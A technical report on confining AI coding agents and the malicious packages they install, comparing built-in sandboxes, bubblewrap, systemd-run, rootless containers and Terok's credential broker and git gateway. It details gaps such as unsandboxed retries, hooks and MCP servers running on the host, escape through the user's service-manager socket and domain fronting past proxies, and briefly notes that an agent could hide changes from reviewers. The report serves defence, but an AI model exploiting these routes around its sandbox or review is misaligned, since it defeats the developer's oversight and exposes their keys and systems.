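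Bubblewrap has no security policy of its own. According to its *README.md*, the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it. For example, `bwrap --bind / / bash` starts a shell that can still change every file the developer can. Whatever the arguments, programs inside the sandbox can't gain extra rights, so `sudo` doesn't work there.

An ordinary user can run bubblewrap only if the system lets ordinary users create user namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts this because attackers have often used them to exploit kernel flaws. Anthropic explains how to make an exception for only `bwrap`. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, which is more than Codex needs.

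Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, keeps the real file paths instead of building a new file tree. The kernel checks each operation against a list of rules called a profile. A rule such as `(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/dev/.ssh"))` makes the SSH folder unreadable for the confined program and everything it starts. Profiles can also block Mach services, some of which would otherwise start programs outside the sandbox. Cursor also considered Apple's App Sandbox, but would have had to sign every program an agent might run.

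### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer enters `/sandbox` or changes a setting. It then applies to the shell commands Claude runs and all processes they start, so it covers `npm install` and any install scripts it runs.

These commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added, except for certain configuration files. But they can read almost the whole computer, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the developer must list them.

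The network rules are stricter. On Linux, each command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection except through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the requested server against a list of allowed servers. The list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the developer about each new server. Environment variables direct programs to the proxy, as in OpenAI's first Windows sandbox, but here a program that doesn't use them can't connect to the outside.

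A command can still end up outside the sandbox. If it fails inside, Claude may run it again without restrictions. The developer has to approve this in manual permission mode, but not when permission prompts are turned off. A rule that always allows npm commands also approves the unrestricted retry. A malicious install script could exploit this by deliberately failing with a message about missing permissions. And if bubblewrap isn't installed, Claude Code runs everything unsandboxed by default.

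The following settings, in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, close these gaps and hide the home directory:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": [".", "~/.nvm"]
    }
  }
}
```

The second entry in `allowRead` is for developers who install Node.js in their home directory with the version manager nvm. Real projects tend to need more exceptions. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for maintainers who handle unpublished security reports, also allows access to Git's settings, tool caches, the folder of the signing program GnuPG and several others. It runs GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox because the tool can't reach the system's password store from inside. It partly makes up for this by adding prompts before the tool's riskier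 subcommands.

### The same package outside the sandbox

Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, as do hooks and local MCP servers. A hook is a command that the agent program runs automatically at a set point, such as after each edit. An MCP server is a separate program that gives the model additional tools, such as access to an issue tracker. Anthropic states that hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access.

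Suppose a project has a hook that formats each file after Claude edits it, and an attacker has compromised the formatter. When Claude runs `npm install` in the sandbox, the sandbox confines any install script. But when Claude edits a file, the hook runs the formatter from `node_modules` on the host without restrictions, whatever the developer's sandbox settings. Malware that runs on import, like that in the AsyncAPI packages, can then read the SSH keys and send them to any server.

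MCP servers carry the same risk, and they may never have been in the sandbox. Many configurations launch them with `npx`, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. Language servers, which analyse code for an editor, can also run compromised code outside the sandbox. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for an editor with its own agent, gives the example of Rust's procedural macros, which run during compilation. The language server rust-analyzer executes them outside the sandbox, so a compromised Rust package could run its code there as soon as the editor analyses the project.

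Codex's sandbox has a similar limit. Package managers and test runners started by a command inherit the sandbox, but OpenAI's *Permissions* says that MCP servers use their own controls. Datadog Security Labs found that once a developer trusts a project, Codex starts the MCP servers defined in it before the first prompt. Hooks need a second approval, which covers the hook's definition but not the contents of the files it runs. A compromised update to a formatter run by a hook would therefore leave the approved definition unchanged.

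### Codex and Cursor by default

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until enabled | On | On where possible, in the recommended mode |
| Files commands can read | Almost all | Broad, unless a profile denies them | Broad, including `~/.ssh` |
| Files they can write | Working and temporary folders | Working and temporary folders | Working and temporary folders |
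| Network | Asks about each new server | Off | Open to a long list of developer sites |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes default settings that keep Codex's commands offline, so the developer has to approve an install as an exception. But OpenAI says the sandbox profile doesn't govern approved exceptions. The command most likely to run malicious code may therefore run without the sandbox.

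Turning on network access for sandboxed commands is safer, because the limits on writing files stay in place. But this setting alone allows connections to any server. To restrict them, the developer also has to turn on `network_proxy` and list the permitted domains. OpenAI doesn't give Codex open network access internally, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Cursor's default is more convenient. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists the npm and PyPI registries among the sites open by default, so most installs work inside the sandbox without a permission prompt. The list also includes `github.com` and all of `googleapis.com`, where an attacker can have an account and receive uploads. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* confirms that `~/.ssh` is readable by default, so a malicious package could read a private key and upload it without leaving the sandbox.

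Since version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, Cursor has offered a setting that lets commands read only the workspace and the system files that common tools need. With the setting on, the only file commands can read in the SSH folder is the list of known servers. Anyone who uses Cursor to install packages should probably turn it on.

### Wrapping the whole agent

Anthropic publishes Claude Code's sandbox program separately as the sandbox runtime, which developers run with the command `srt`. If the developer starts Claude Code through it, the restrictions also apply to the file tools, hooks and MCP servers, so the formatter in the example above would stay confined. The runtime also works with other agents. It is still a research preview, and Anthropic says its configuration format may change.

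*Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime* applies the runtime to OpenCode, an agent without its own sandbox. When the author asked OpenCode for a banner with the Terraform logo, it searched the entire disk for a suitable image. The runtime blocks network access and most writes until the user allows them, but it leaves reading open by default, as in Claude Code. The author's first configuration blocked only `~/.ssh` and left the rest of the home directory readable. The second blocks the whole home directory except selected folders. On Linux, the runtime does this by mounting the host's files read-only, covering the blocked folders with empty ones and mounting the permitted folders on top.

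Unix sockets caused more trouble. On Linux, the runtime blocks them with a seccomp filter, which can detect that a program is trying to open a socket but can't read the path it will connect to, so the runtime must allow all Unix sockets or none. The author needed one for the package manager Nix and had to allow them all, including those of Docker and the SSH agent if the user has permission to access them. For a user in the `docker` group, this effectively gives the sandbox root on the host. Apache Magpie allows all sockets on Linux only together with rules that hide the host's sensitive ones. On macOS, Seatbelt can allow a single socket by its path.

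### McCanna's bubblewrap command

McCanna also wraps the whole agent, but calls bubblewrap directly. The command runs under the developer's own account. Its options, in order, do the following:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--ro-bind` for `/usr`, `/lib`, `/lib64`, `/bin` | Shows the host's programs and libraries, read-only |
| `--ro-bind` for five entries in `/etc` | Provides what programs need to look up servers, check certificates and show account names |
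| `--ro-bind` for `~/.gitconfig` and `~/.nvm` | Provides Git's settings and Node.js, read-only |
| `--bind` for the project and `~/.claude` | Makes the project and Claude Code's login and settings writable |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | Replaces the shared temporary folder with an empty one |
| `--proc /proc`, `--dev /dev` | Adds process information and a minimal set of devices |
| `--share-net` | Keeps the host's network |
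| `--unshare-pid` | Hides the host's other processes |
| `--die-with-parent` | Ends the sandbox when the program that started it ends |
| `--chdir` | Starts in the project folder |
| `--ro-bind /dev/null` over `.env`, `.env.local` and `.env.production` | Hides these three files |
| `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions` | Starts Claude Code without permission prompts |

Anthropic's runtime lets the agent read the whole disk except for what the user blocks, while McCanna's command gives the agent access only to what it lists. If a needed folder is missing from McCanna's list, a tool stops working and somebody notices, but a folder that a user of the runtime forgets to block stays readable without anyone noticing. McCanna's list omits `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws`, the browser profiles and Docker's socket, so the agent can't access them.

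The three `.env` files are inside the mounted project, so McCanna covers each one with the empty device `/dev/null`, much like the empty file in the container example. These lines come after the project mount in the command because, according to Debian's manual page, bubblewrap applies such options in the order given. If they came first, the project mount would cover them and expose the secrets again. The lines also protect only the exact paths listed, so a file called `.env.staging`, or a `.env` in a subfolder, stays readable.

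Bubblewrap leaves other gaps that are easier to miss. It passes on the developer's environment variables unless the command includes `--clearenv`, so a token exported in the terminal is available to every package. It separates the network only on request, so removing `--share-net` from this command would not cut off network access. Malware in the sandbox can therefore also reach services on the host's `localhost`. Debian adds that without `--new-session` or a suitable seccomp filter, a program can type into the terminal it runs in. Malware could use this to enter a command that the developer's shell runs after the sandbox has closed, although recent kernels can disable the feature that allows it.

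The next table compares how this command and Claude Code's built-in sandbox handle the six payload actions. The sandbox results assume default settings and a developer who has approved the npm registry.

| Payload action | Claude Code's sandbox | McCanna's command |
|---|---|---|
| Read secrets | Works for nearly everything the developer can read | Limited to the project, environment variables and Claude Code's login |
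| Send them out | Only to approved servers, here the npm registry | Works |
| Republish itself | Works if the malware finds a publishing token | Fails unless a token is in the project or an environment variable |
| Plant files that run later | Limited to the project and temporary folder | Works in the project and `~/.claude` |
| Start a background service | Can't install one in the home directory | Ends with the session |
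| Delete files | Limited to the project and temporary folder | Limited to the project and `~/.claude` |

The third row describes a weakness created by approving the registry. npm uses the same server for downloading and publishing packages, and `~/.npmrc`, which can hold the publishing token, is readable by default. A worm such as the one in the TanStack packages could therefore republish itself from inside Claude Code's sandbox, and it could also put stolen data in the packages it publishes. Denying access to the home directory, as in the settings above, prevents the worm from reading the token unless the token is also in an environment variable.

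### Whose sandbox to trust

McCanna argues that developers shouldn't rely on the maker of an agent to confine it. Like McCanna, users of Anthropic's runtime have to trust the kernel and bubblewrap, but they also have to trust Anthropic's code, its choice of settings and its distribution through npm. A bug in Claude Code could leave the restrictions inactive. A command that developers write themselves to confine an agent also works for agents from other companies.

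Anthropic's own documentation gives some support to the concern about bugs. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn the unrestricted second attempt back on after the developer had forbidden it in their user settings. The concern about npm is also reasonable, because attackers have taken over many trusted packages. If an attacker compromised Claude Code, its built-in sandbox wouldn't help, because the malicious code would be in the program that sets up the sandbox. McCanna's command would start the compromised release inside a sandbox that came from the Linux distribution.

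A minimum release age would reduce this risk. Apache Magpie waits, normally for a day, before adopting new versions of bubblewrap, but it always installs the newest Claude Code because each release may fix flaws in its sandbox. This is defensible, but it means the program with the most access has no waiting period.

McCanna concedes that users who build their own sandbox are responsible for any subtle mistakes in it, and that nobody else watches for new ways around it. McCanna's own command, for example, leaves the network open and lets the sandbox inherit environment variables. Users can make such mistakes with a vendor's tool too, as the OpenCode user's first configuration shows, but the tool provides a network filter that few people would build for themselves. For a developer who can read a `bwrap` command and is willing to test it, neither choice is clearly safer.

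### When a container is better

The built-in sandbox is enough for a developer who stays at the keyboard, already has the project's tools installed, blocks reads of the home directory and has no hooks or MCP servers that run the project's packages. It takes a few minutes to set up, and the agent uses the same tools as the developer. *Sandboxing OpenCode* prefers it to a container because a container image needs its own copy of every tool.

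The first reason to use a container instead is to install system packages. If a project needs a database library from the Linux distribution, the agent can't install it under bubblewrap, where `sudo` doesn't work and the system folders are normally read-only, so the developer has to install it on the host. With a container, the developer can add the library to the image or let the agent install it as root inside the container, and the host stays unchanged.

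Background services are also hard to run in these sandboxes. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, `localhost` is private to each command, so tests can't reach a development server that an earlier command started, or a database on the host. Docker commands don't work in it. For both cases, Anthropic suggests running these commands outside the sandbox, but warns that `docker compose` reads its configuration from a file in the project. Claude or a malicious package can edit that file. In a container, the application, its tests and a database can all run behind the same boundary.

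Anthropic says the built-in sandbox isn't sufficient for unattended work, because it restricts only shell commands. When permission prompts are off, Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands connect by default to servers that aren't on the list of allowed servers. The sandbox runtime can replace a container for unattended work if it wraps the whole agent and the project needs no system packages or services.

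Developers who run a coding agent in a container may have to turn off or weaken the agent's own sandbox, because Docker's restrictions can stop bubblewrap from working. When that happens, OpenAI recommends turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode, which Anthropic advises using only if the container already provides enough isolation.

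## How far does isolation depend on systemd, daemons and root?

The features that hide files and processes from a malicious package are part of the Linux kernel, so they work on any distribution. Bubblewrap sets them up without any other program, Docker uses a daemon that normally runs as root, and rootless containers usually rely on systemd for their memory and process limits. A developer without systemd can still keep a package away from the SSH keys, but may lose those limits without noticing.

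### What an init system does for a sandbox

The init system is the first process on a Unix machine, and it starts and supervises the other services until shutdown. Most Linux distributions use systemd, while Alpine uses OpenRC and Void uses runit. A sandbox around a single command doesn't need an init system. One helps if the sandbox has its own daemon that must start at boot, or if an ordinary user wants to limit resources.

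Resource limits depend on cgroups, which the kernel arranges in a tree. According to systemd's *CGROUP DELEGATION*, systemd manages the top of the tree, and only one process should manage each cgroup so that programs don't interfere with each other. systemd can delegate a branch to another program, which can then create cgroups and set limits within it. Each logged-in user has a service manager running under their own account, and systemd delegates a branch to it. A rootless container's memory limit is normally set in that branch.

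By default, ordinary users can typically limit only memory and the number of processes, according to Docker's *Tips*. That is why the Podman command for Claude Code had no processor limit. An administrator can delegate the other controls in a configuration file, but in an unresolved Red Hat bug report, the change didn't take full effect after a reboot until someone reloaded systemd's configuration. Delegation also requires cgroups version 2. Systemd doesn't allow delegation to ordinary users on version 1 because it would be unsafe.

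A user's service manager normally stops when the user logs out. `loginctl enable-linger` makes it start at boot and keep running after logout, which rootless Docker needs to start at boot. Enabling lingering for an agent's account also helps malware, because a planted user service could then start at every boot.

systemd can also store a secret and pass it to a single service. The processes in that service can read the secret while it runs, so this doesn't protect it from a package that the service itself installs.

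### Daemons and direct children

Docker's daemon starts containers on request, while Podman and bubblewrap start their programs directly. Processes inherit some restrictions, such as Landlock's, from the process that starts them, so a program that a restricted agent starts with bubblewrap keeps those restrictions. A container that the agent requests from Docker runs without them, even in rootless mode, because the daemon was already running outside the agent's restrictions.

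| Route | What runs as root | What needs systemd | Without systemd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker with its root daemon | The daemon | Nothing | Everything works, including limits |
| Rootless Docker | Only small helpers that assign user IDs | Resource limits and automatic start | Containers run, but Docker ignores the limits |
| Rootless Podman | The same helpers | Resource limits, in the usual set-up | Containers may run without limits or fail to start |
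| `systemd-run` | The system's service manager | Everything | Unavailable |
| `systemd-nspawn` | The launcher, or system services that help it | Everything | Unavailable |
| Bubblewrap | Nothing, if users may create namespaces | Nothing | Works as before, with no resource limits of its own |

When its daemon runs as root, Docker can still limit a container's CPU and memory without systemd, because root can write to the cgroup tree directly. A reply in the Docker forum thread *Is having systemd a requirement for limiting container cpu/memory?* points to the daemon's `cgroupfs` setting for this.

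Rootless Docker gives up some protection even with systemd. Docker's *Troubleshooting* lists AppArmor, a kernel module that restricts individual programs, among the features rootless mode doesn't support. Without systemd, the developer starts the daemon with `dockerd-rootless.sh` and has to create a private folder for its socket. Docker advises against putting this folder under `/tmp`, where another program might be able to tamper with it after it is checked but before it is used.

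systemd can limit the resources a Bubblewrap sandbox uses. Putting `systemd-run --user --scope -p MemoryMax=4G -p TasksMax=1000` before the `bwrap` command runs the whole sandbox in a cgroup with those limits. With `--scope`, `systemd-run` starts the program itself rather than through the service manager, so the program keeps the caller's environment and restrictions.

### Rootless Podman on Alpine

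The earlier Podman command sets `--memory=4g` and `--pids-limit=1000`. Rootless Containers' *Podman* lists cgroup version 2 and systemd as conditions for these options. Alpine can provide cgroup version 2 but not systemd, so when a developer runs the command there, nothing delegates a branch of the cgroup tree to them by default.

The container may then fail to start. In *cant use distrobox due to permission error podman behaves weirdly*, a user of Alpine's development version with Podman 5.5.2 could create a container, but starting it failed with an error that a rootless container needed "no limits" and no cgroup path. This is one person's report, and other Alpine machines may behave differently. But Red Hat's *Rootless podman user cannot run containers with cgroups V2 enabled* describes a similar failure when the control for process counts is missing. The command in that case set no limit,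 so Podman had presumably added one by default.

The container may also start without its limits, which is worse because someone who had typed `--memory=4g` might not check that the limit was applied. On a machine without systemd, the Docker forum user's rootless container showed a memory limit of 0B, and Docker reported that it had no way to manage cgroups.

One workaround is to set `cgroup_manager = "cgroupfs"` in Podman's configuration, so that Podman manages cgroups without systemd. Rocky Linux's *migrating cgroup v1 to v2* recommends this for computing clusters where users have no login session. The setting lets containers run, but Podman still needs permission to write to the cgroup tree. When Red Hat tested a pre-release of Podman 5.6 with this setting, a group of containers with a 256 MB limit didn't have the expected cgroup.

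An administrator can grant that permission without systemd. The source code in *gnu services containers* shows how the Guix distribution, which has its own init system, does this at boot. Guix gives a chosen group ownership of the cgroup tree and turns on the controls for processors, memory and process counts. So rootless limits don't depend on systemd in principle, only on some privileged program that delegates the tree. But Guix delegates the tree from the top, whereas systemd gives each user a separate branch, so Guix's method may let the agent's account interfere with cgroups that belong to others.

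The older `ulimit` command is a weak substitute because it limits each process separately. A hundred processes limited to 64 MB each can still use 6.4 GB together. Docker warns that code in the container can disable such limits.

Whatever the distribution, a developer can check whether a limit works:

```
podman run --rm --memory=256m docker.io/library/alpine \
  cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max
```

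The output should be 268435456, which is 256 MB in bytes. If it is `max`, or the file doesn't exist, the container has no memory limit of its own.

None of the six payload actions becomes easier without these limits, because the mounts and the user ID translation still work. But the developer loses protection against runaway processes like those of the LiteLLM malware, which could then crash the whole machine.

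### Why distributions restrict user namespaces

Rootless Docker and rootless Podman, like bubblewrap, work only if ordinary users can create user namespaces. A process that creates one counts as root inside it, so it can mount some kinds of file system and configure its own network. This gives ordinary users access to kernel code that only administrators could reach before, and a flaw in that code can let any account become root on the host. A participant in *Claude Code and security isolation*, a discussion among users of the NixOS distribution, mentions an article about such a case, "User namespaces + overlayfs = root privileges". Overlayfs, which containers use heavily, is a file system that stacks one folder on top of another.

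Ubuntu's restriction exempts programs that have a suitable AppArmor profile. Docker's Ubuntu package works without extra set-up because Ubuntu already ships a profile for `rootlesskit`, the program that creates the namespaces. Developers who use Docker's installation script have to write a profile for `~/bin/rootlesskit`. This location undermines the restriction because malware in the same account can replace the file and gain its exemption. The packaged version is in a system folder that only root can change.

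Anthropic's profile for bubblewrap also names a file in a system folder, and it applies only to `bwrap`, not to commands inside the sandbox. But malware outside the sandbox can run `bwrap` too, so the exemption probably undoes part of the protection Ubuntu intended.

Other systems use kernel settings that disable user namespaces or limit their number. If the limit is zero, rootless Docker fails with the message "no space left on device", even though the failure is unrelated to disk space.

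A developer who leaves the restriction fully in place can only use tools that start sandboxes as root. On a machine that runs coding agents, exempting one packaged program is usually better, because malware needs a working kernel exploit to take advantage of the exemption, whereas without a sandbox it can read `~/.ssh` with no exploit.

### One install command under systemd-run

`systemd-run` starts a command as a temporary service, with the same options that distributions use to restrict their own services. In this example, the agent's copy of a project is in `/srv/agent/shop`, and Node.js is installed system-wide:

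```
sudo systemd-run --pty --collect \
  --uid=agent --working-directory=/srv/agent/shop \
  -E npm_config_cache=/tmp/npm \
  -p ProtectSystem=strict -p ReadWritePaths=/srv/agent/shop \
  -p ProtectHome=tmpfs -p PrivateTmp=yes \
  -p NoNewPrivileges=yes -p InaccessiblePaths=-/run/docker.sock \
  -p MemoryMax=4G -p TasksMax=1000 \
  -p IPAddressAllow=127.0.0.53 -p IPAddressDeny=localhost \
  npm install
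```

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--pty`, `--collect` | Show the output in the terminal and clear up the service afterwards |
| `--uid`, `--working-directory` | Run npm under the agent's account, in the project |
| `-E npm_config_cache=…` | Moves npm's cache, because the home directory is hidden |
| `ProtectSystem=strict`, `ReadWritePaths=` | Make nearly all files read-only except the project |
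| `ProtectHome=tmpfs` | Covers `/home`, `/root` and `/run/user` with empty folders |
| `PrivateTmp=yes` | Provides separate temporary folders and deletes their contents afterwards |
| `NoNewPrivileges=yes` | Stops programs such as `sudo` from gaining rights |
| `InaccessiblePaths=` | Hides Docker's socket, if there is one |
| `MemoryMax=`, `TasksMax=` | Limit memory and the number of processes and threads |
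| `IPAddressAllow=`, `IPAddressDeny=` | Block services on `localhost`, except systemd's DNS resolver |

The Docker socket needs its own option because `ProtectSystem=strict`, like a read-only mount, doesn't block connections to it. The filters in the last row stop malware from connecting to the developer's databases on `localhost`, which the separate-account set-up doesn't prevent. They match IP addresses rather than server names, so they are a poor way to allow only the npm registry.

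This setup would restrict a malicious install script about as much as a container would. The script couldn't read the developer's keys, and it could change or delete only the project. It also couldn't read tokens exported in the developer's terminal, because the service starts with a clean environment. When npm exits, systemd by default kills any processes the script has left running. However, the script could send the project's contents to any internet server, and it could read world-readable host files outside the home directories, whereas a container would hide those files. It could also read the environment variables of other programs running under the agent's account, unless the developer adds `PrivatePIDs=yes`, which requires systemd 257.

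The sandbox covers only this one command. Malware that runs on import starts later, when the agent runs the tests, so the tests need to be sandboxed too. The agent also can't start the sandbox itself, because starting a system service requires an administrator's approval. Letting it run `systemd-run` through `sudo` would give it root. A safer choice is to let it start one fixed service whose definition it can't edit.

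`DynamicUser=yes` creates a temporary account for the service, with a UID between 61184 and 65519, and turns on several of the options above. It suits a service that keeps its data in folders managed by systemd, but not an install into an existing project. The temporary account would need write access to the project and would own the new `node_modules`. systemd later reuses the UID, so an unrelated service might be able to change those files. `DynamicUser=yes` also makes home directories read-only by default but doesn't hide them, so `ProtectHome=tmpfs` is still necessary.

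According to systemd's manual, many of these options switch off without an error if the kernel or a surrounding container doesn't support them. Running `ls -A /home` once in place of `npm install` shows whether the folder is actually empty.

### What a user-level manager can't enforce

`systemd-run --user` sends the command to the user's own service manager and needs no administrator. It also offers less protection:

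| Option | With `--user` |
|---|---|
| `User=`, `DynamicUser=` | Can't switch to another account |
| `ProtectHome=`, `ReadWritePaths=`, `PrivateTmp=` | Work only if the user may create user namespaces |
| `IPAddressAllow=`, `IPAddressDeny=` | No effect |
| `MemoryMax=`, `TasksMax=` | Work if systemd has delegated these controls |

In current versions of systemd, most file restrictions work for user services once the service has its own user namespace, which `PrivateUsers=yes` requests explicitly. ArchWiki's *systemd/Sandboxing* is therefore too pessimistic in concluding that user services can't be sandboxed properly.

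systemd's network filter still doesn't work for user services. Farblos, in *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes*, ran a shell with `IPAddressDeny=any` and tried to ping an outside server. All three packets were lost under the system manager but got through with `--user`. Lennart Poettering, one of systemd's creators, explained that the filter uses eBPF to load small programs into the kernel, which only privileged processes can do (Poettering, 2022). `PrivateNetwork=yes` works for user services with a user namespace, but it cuts the command off from the network completely, so npm couldn't download anything.

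### The case for and against systemd's tools

`systemd-run` is already installed on most distributions, and there is no image to build or update. The install command above uses the host's own Node.js, which the distribution patches. `ProtectHome=` dates from systemd 214, and current versions are past 260. System services have used this and the other main `systemd-run` options for years, though that is not a test against package malware.

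The command won't work on Alpine, Void or macOS, so a team with mixed machines would need a second solution. Distributions with older versions of systemd also lack its newer options. systemd is a large body of code, and parts of it run as root. This is a stronger objection for someone choosing a distribution than for someone already using systemd, whose machine runs that code anyway. Installing Docker would add another root daemon.

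`systemd-nspawn` is closer to a container program, since it runs commands in a separate file tree. It used to require root, and its full feature set still does. Current versions can run without privileges, with help from two system services. In this mode they accept only disk images or folders with specially assigned owners, and they offer fewer network options. The older version in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 accepts only disk images in this mode, according to systemd's manual for that release.

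According to systemd's manual, code inside a systemd-nspawn container started as root can easily get around the sandbox unless it runs in a user namespace, so untrusted code must always run in one. A developer who wants to install packages from an image will usually find rootless Podman easier to set up safely.

### Keeping the user's session out of the sandbox

Programs reach the user's service manager through sockets in `/run/user/<UID>`. Most requests travel over D-Bus, the message system used by desktop programs. When a sandboxed program requests a new service, the manager starts the service as its own child process, according to systemd's manual for `systemd-run`. The new process therefore sees the same files as the manager and has none of the sandbox's restrictions.

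If a sandbox hides `~/.ssh` but includes this socket, a malicious package inside could use the manager to copy `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519` into the project folder. The copy would run outside the sandbox with the developer's rights, and the package could then read the key from the project. The package could also use the manager to start a lasting background service, like the one the LiteLLM malware tried to install, or to set a timer that runs a command next week. `NoNewPrivileges=` doesn't help, because it covers only the service's own processes and their descendants. Docker's socket has the same problem, except that there the attacker gets root's rights instead of the developer's.

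claude-code-nix-sandbox's *systemd-nspawn Container Backend* shows how this can happen in practice. The tool starts a container as root and then switches to the developer's UID. So that desktop programs work, it forwards the display, the sound system, the SSH agent and both the system's and the user's D-Bus connections. It also mounts the SSH keys read-only. A wrapper keeps the browser Chromium away from the user's connection, but nothing similar is described for other programs. A compromised package could therefore probably ask the developer's service manager to run commands on the host, though it could read the SSH keys without going to that trouble.

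McCanna's bubblewrap command and the earlier Podman command don't include `/run/user`, so neither exposes the sockets there. The OpenCode user who allowed all Unix sockets for Nix may have exposed them, because Anthropic's runtime starts from the host's whole file tree. Some Unix sockets have no path, so hiding folders doesn't block them. They belong to the network namespace, so a sandbox that shares the host's network can reach them.

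A separate account for the agent limits the damage if the socket is accessible inside the sandbox. The agent's processes can't normally use the developer's service manager, and the agent account's own manager can start services only with that account's rights.

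## How are secrets and network access controlled inside a sandbox?

In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) report that a container alone was not enough for running coding agents unsupervised, though they had first expected it to be. The agent needs a key for its model provider and often access to a repository, and a malicious package in the same container can take both. The researchers concluded that the key must stay hidden from the program that uses it. Their open-source tool, Terok, runs agents in rootless Podman containers and adds controls on secrets, network connections and Git.

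### What Terok protects

Terok's trust model treats the language model, any instructions hidden in the data it reads, and the code it writes as untrusted. It treats the host, the kernel, Podman's isolation and Terok's own components outside the container as trusted. It does not cover container escapes, a compromised host or a dishonest model provider. Terok's *Security & Design*, which covers the firewall, assumes the attacker can run any code in the container, so it also applies to a compromised package.

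Vyskočil and colleagues divide the surroundings of an agent into five scopes:

| Scope | What belongs to it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The developer's machine and other projects | Container, firewall |
| Container | The agent, its tools and a copy of the project | None, because the agent may do anything here |
| Git forge | The project's shared repository on GitHub or a similar service | Git gateway, firewall |
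| LLM provider | The model service and the developer's access to it | Credential vault, firewall |
| Rest of the world | Package registries, websites and the software's users | Firewall, human review |

The firewall blocks every outgoing connection that isn't on an allowlist. The credential vault keeps the real keys on the host, and the git gateway holds the agent's commits there until a person has reviewed them. None of the four safeguards needs systemd. According to its PyPI page, Terok uses a systemd user session, if available, only as an extra way to protect its credential store's password.

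### One request and one commit

Terok's *Vault Integration* describes how the agent can use a key that isn't in its container. With Claude Code and an Anthropic API key, a request takes this path:

1. When Terok starts the container, it creates a stand-in for the key, called a phantom token, which is valid for one task and one provider. It puts the token in `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the address of a broker on the host.
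2. Claude Code sends its request to the broker with the phantom token in the header. The firewall allows the connection because Terok has opened the broker's port.
3. The broker looks up the token, finds the project, task and provider it belongs to, and replaces it with the real key.
4. The broker forwards the request to Anthropic over an encrypted connection and returns the answer.

A package that steals the phantom token can't use it anywhere else, because only the broker recognises it. This protection doesn't cover GitHub Copilot, which Terok doesn't yet route through the broker. Claude subscribers, who log in instead of using an API key, must either put their real token in the container or give up some subscription features.

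Commits have their own route. In the gatekeeping mode that Terok's *Git Gate and Security Modes* describes, it works as follows:

1. Terok copies the project from GitHub to a bare repository on the host, which has no working files.
2. The container clones this copy, and Git's default remote, `origin`, points to it.
3. The agent commits its work and pushes a branch to the copy on the host.
4. The developer inspects the branch and, if it is acceptable, pushes it to GitHub.

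The developer has to review only the combined result, not each commit. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review is hard if the agent hides something on purpose, and the same goes for a worm that infects source files. Terok also has an online mode, in which the agent pushes directly to GitHub and nobody has to review the changes first.

The gateway only sets where Git pushes by default. Malware can add another remote, so Terok relies on the firewall to block pushes to it. But Terok's *Security* lists git hosts among the sites the firewall allows, so malware could push stolen data to the attacker's own repository using a token that came with the malware. It normally can't write to the developer's repository, because the container has no credentials for it. But it could if the developer registers an SSH key with write access, or connects GitHub's command-line tool to the vault, which makes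 the broker add the real GitHub token to the malware's requests too.

Terok's *Concepts* shows that all tasks in all projects mount the same settings folder for each agent, such as `.claude`. A malicious package in one project could probably add a hook there that runs in another project's container.

| Payload action | Result in Terok's gatekeeping mode |
|---|---|
| Read secrets | Fails for the host's files and keys in the vault; works for secrets in the project and any real token in the container |
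| Send them out | Limited to allowed servers, which may include GitHub, and to DNS lookups |
| Republish itself | Fails unless the malware finds a publishing token or gets a malicious commit past the reviewer |
| Plant files that run later | Works in the project copy and the shared settings |
| Start a background service | Works until the container stops |
| Delete files | Limited to the project copy and the shared settings |

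These results are deductions from the design. Vyskočil and colleagues explain which risks each safeguard should cover but report no tests with real or simulated attacks. The software is also new and had reached version 0.10.1 by November 2026.

### Filtering by address and by name

An egress allowlist can filter by network address or by server name, and Terok's firewall filters by address. While Podman creates a container, it runs a small program called a hook, which loads nftables rules into the container's network namespace. If the hook fails, Podman stops the container instead of letting it run unfiltered. Code inside the container can't change the rules because it lacks the necessary capabilities.

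Packets carry IP addresses rather than server names, so Terok looks up each allowed server and adds its IPv4 and IPv6 addresses to the rules. The rules allow DNS lookups and connections to the listed addresses and to Terok's own services on the host. They reject everything else, including the private address ranges that companies use for internal servers, unless the developer has explicitly listed one.

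Address rules apply to every program, whatever protocol it uses, but they are imprecise. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses, so allowing one site can also allow others that share its address.

A proxy can check server names instead. To open an HTTPS connection, a program asks the proxy for a tunnel to a named server. The proxy can read that name but not the encrypted traffic that follows. Malware can exploit this through domain fronting, in which it requests a tunnel to an allowed site at a large hosting company, then asks for a different site at the same company once the connection is encrypted. Docker's *Network policies*, written for an earlier version of the company's sandboxes, warns about this technique.

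The proxy can close this gap by decrypting the traffic, checking it and encrypting it again. The sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, and programs that accept only the real server's certificate stop working. Docker offered a bypass that forwards those programs' traffic without inspection.

The `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores proxy settings by default, as Anthropic points out, so it fails in a sandbox that can reach the network only through a proxy.

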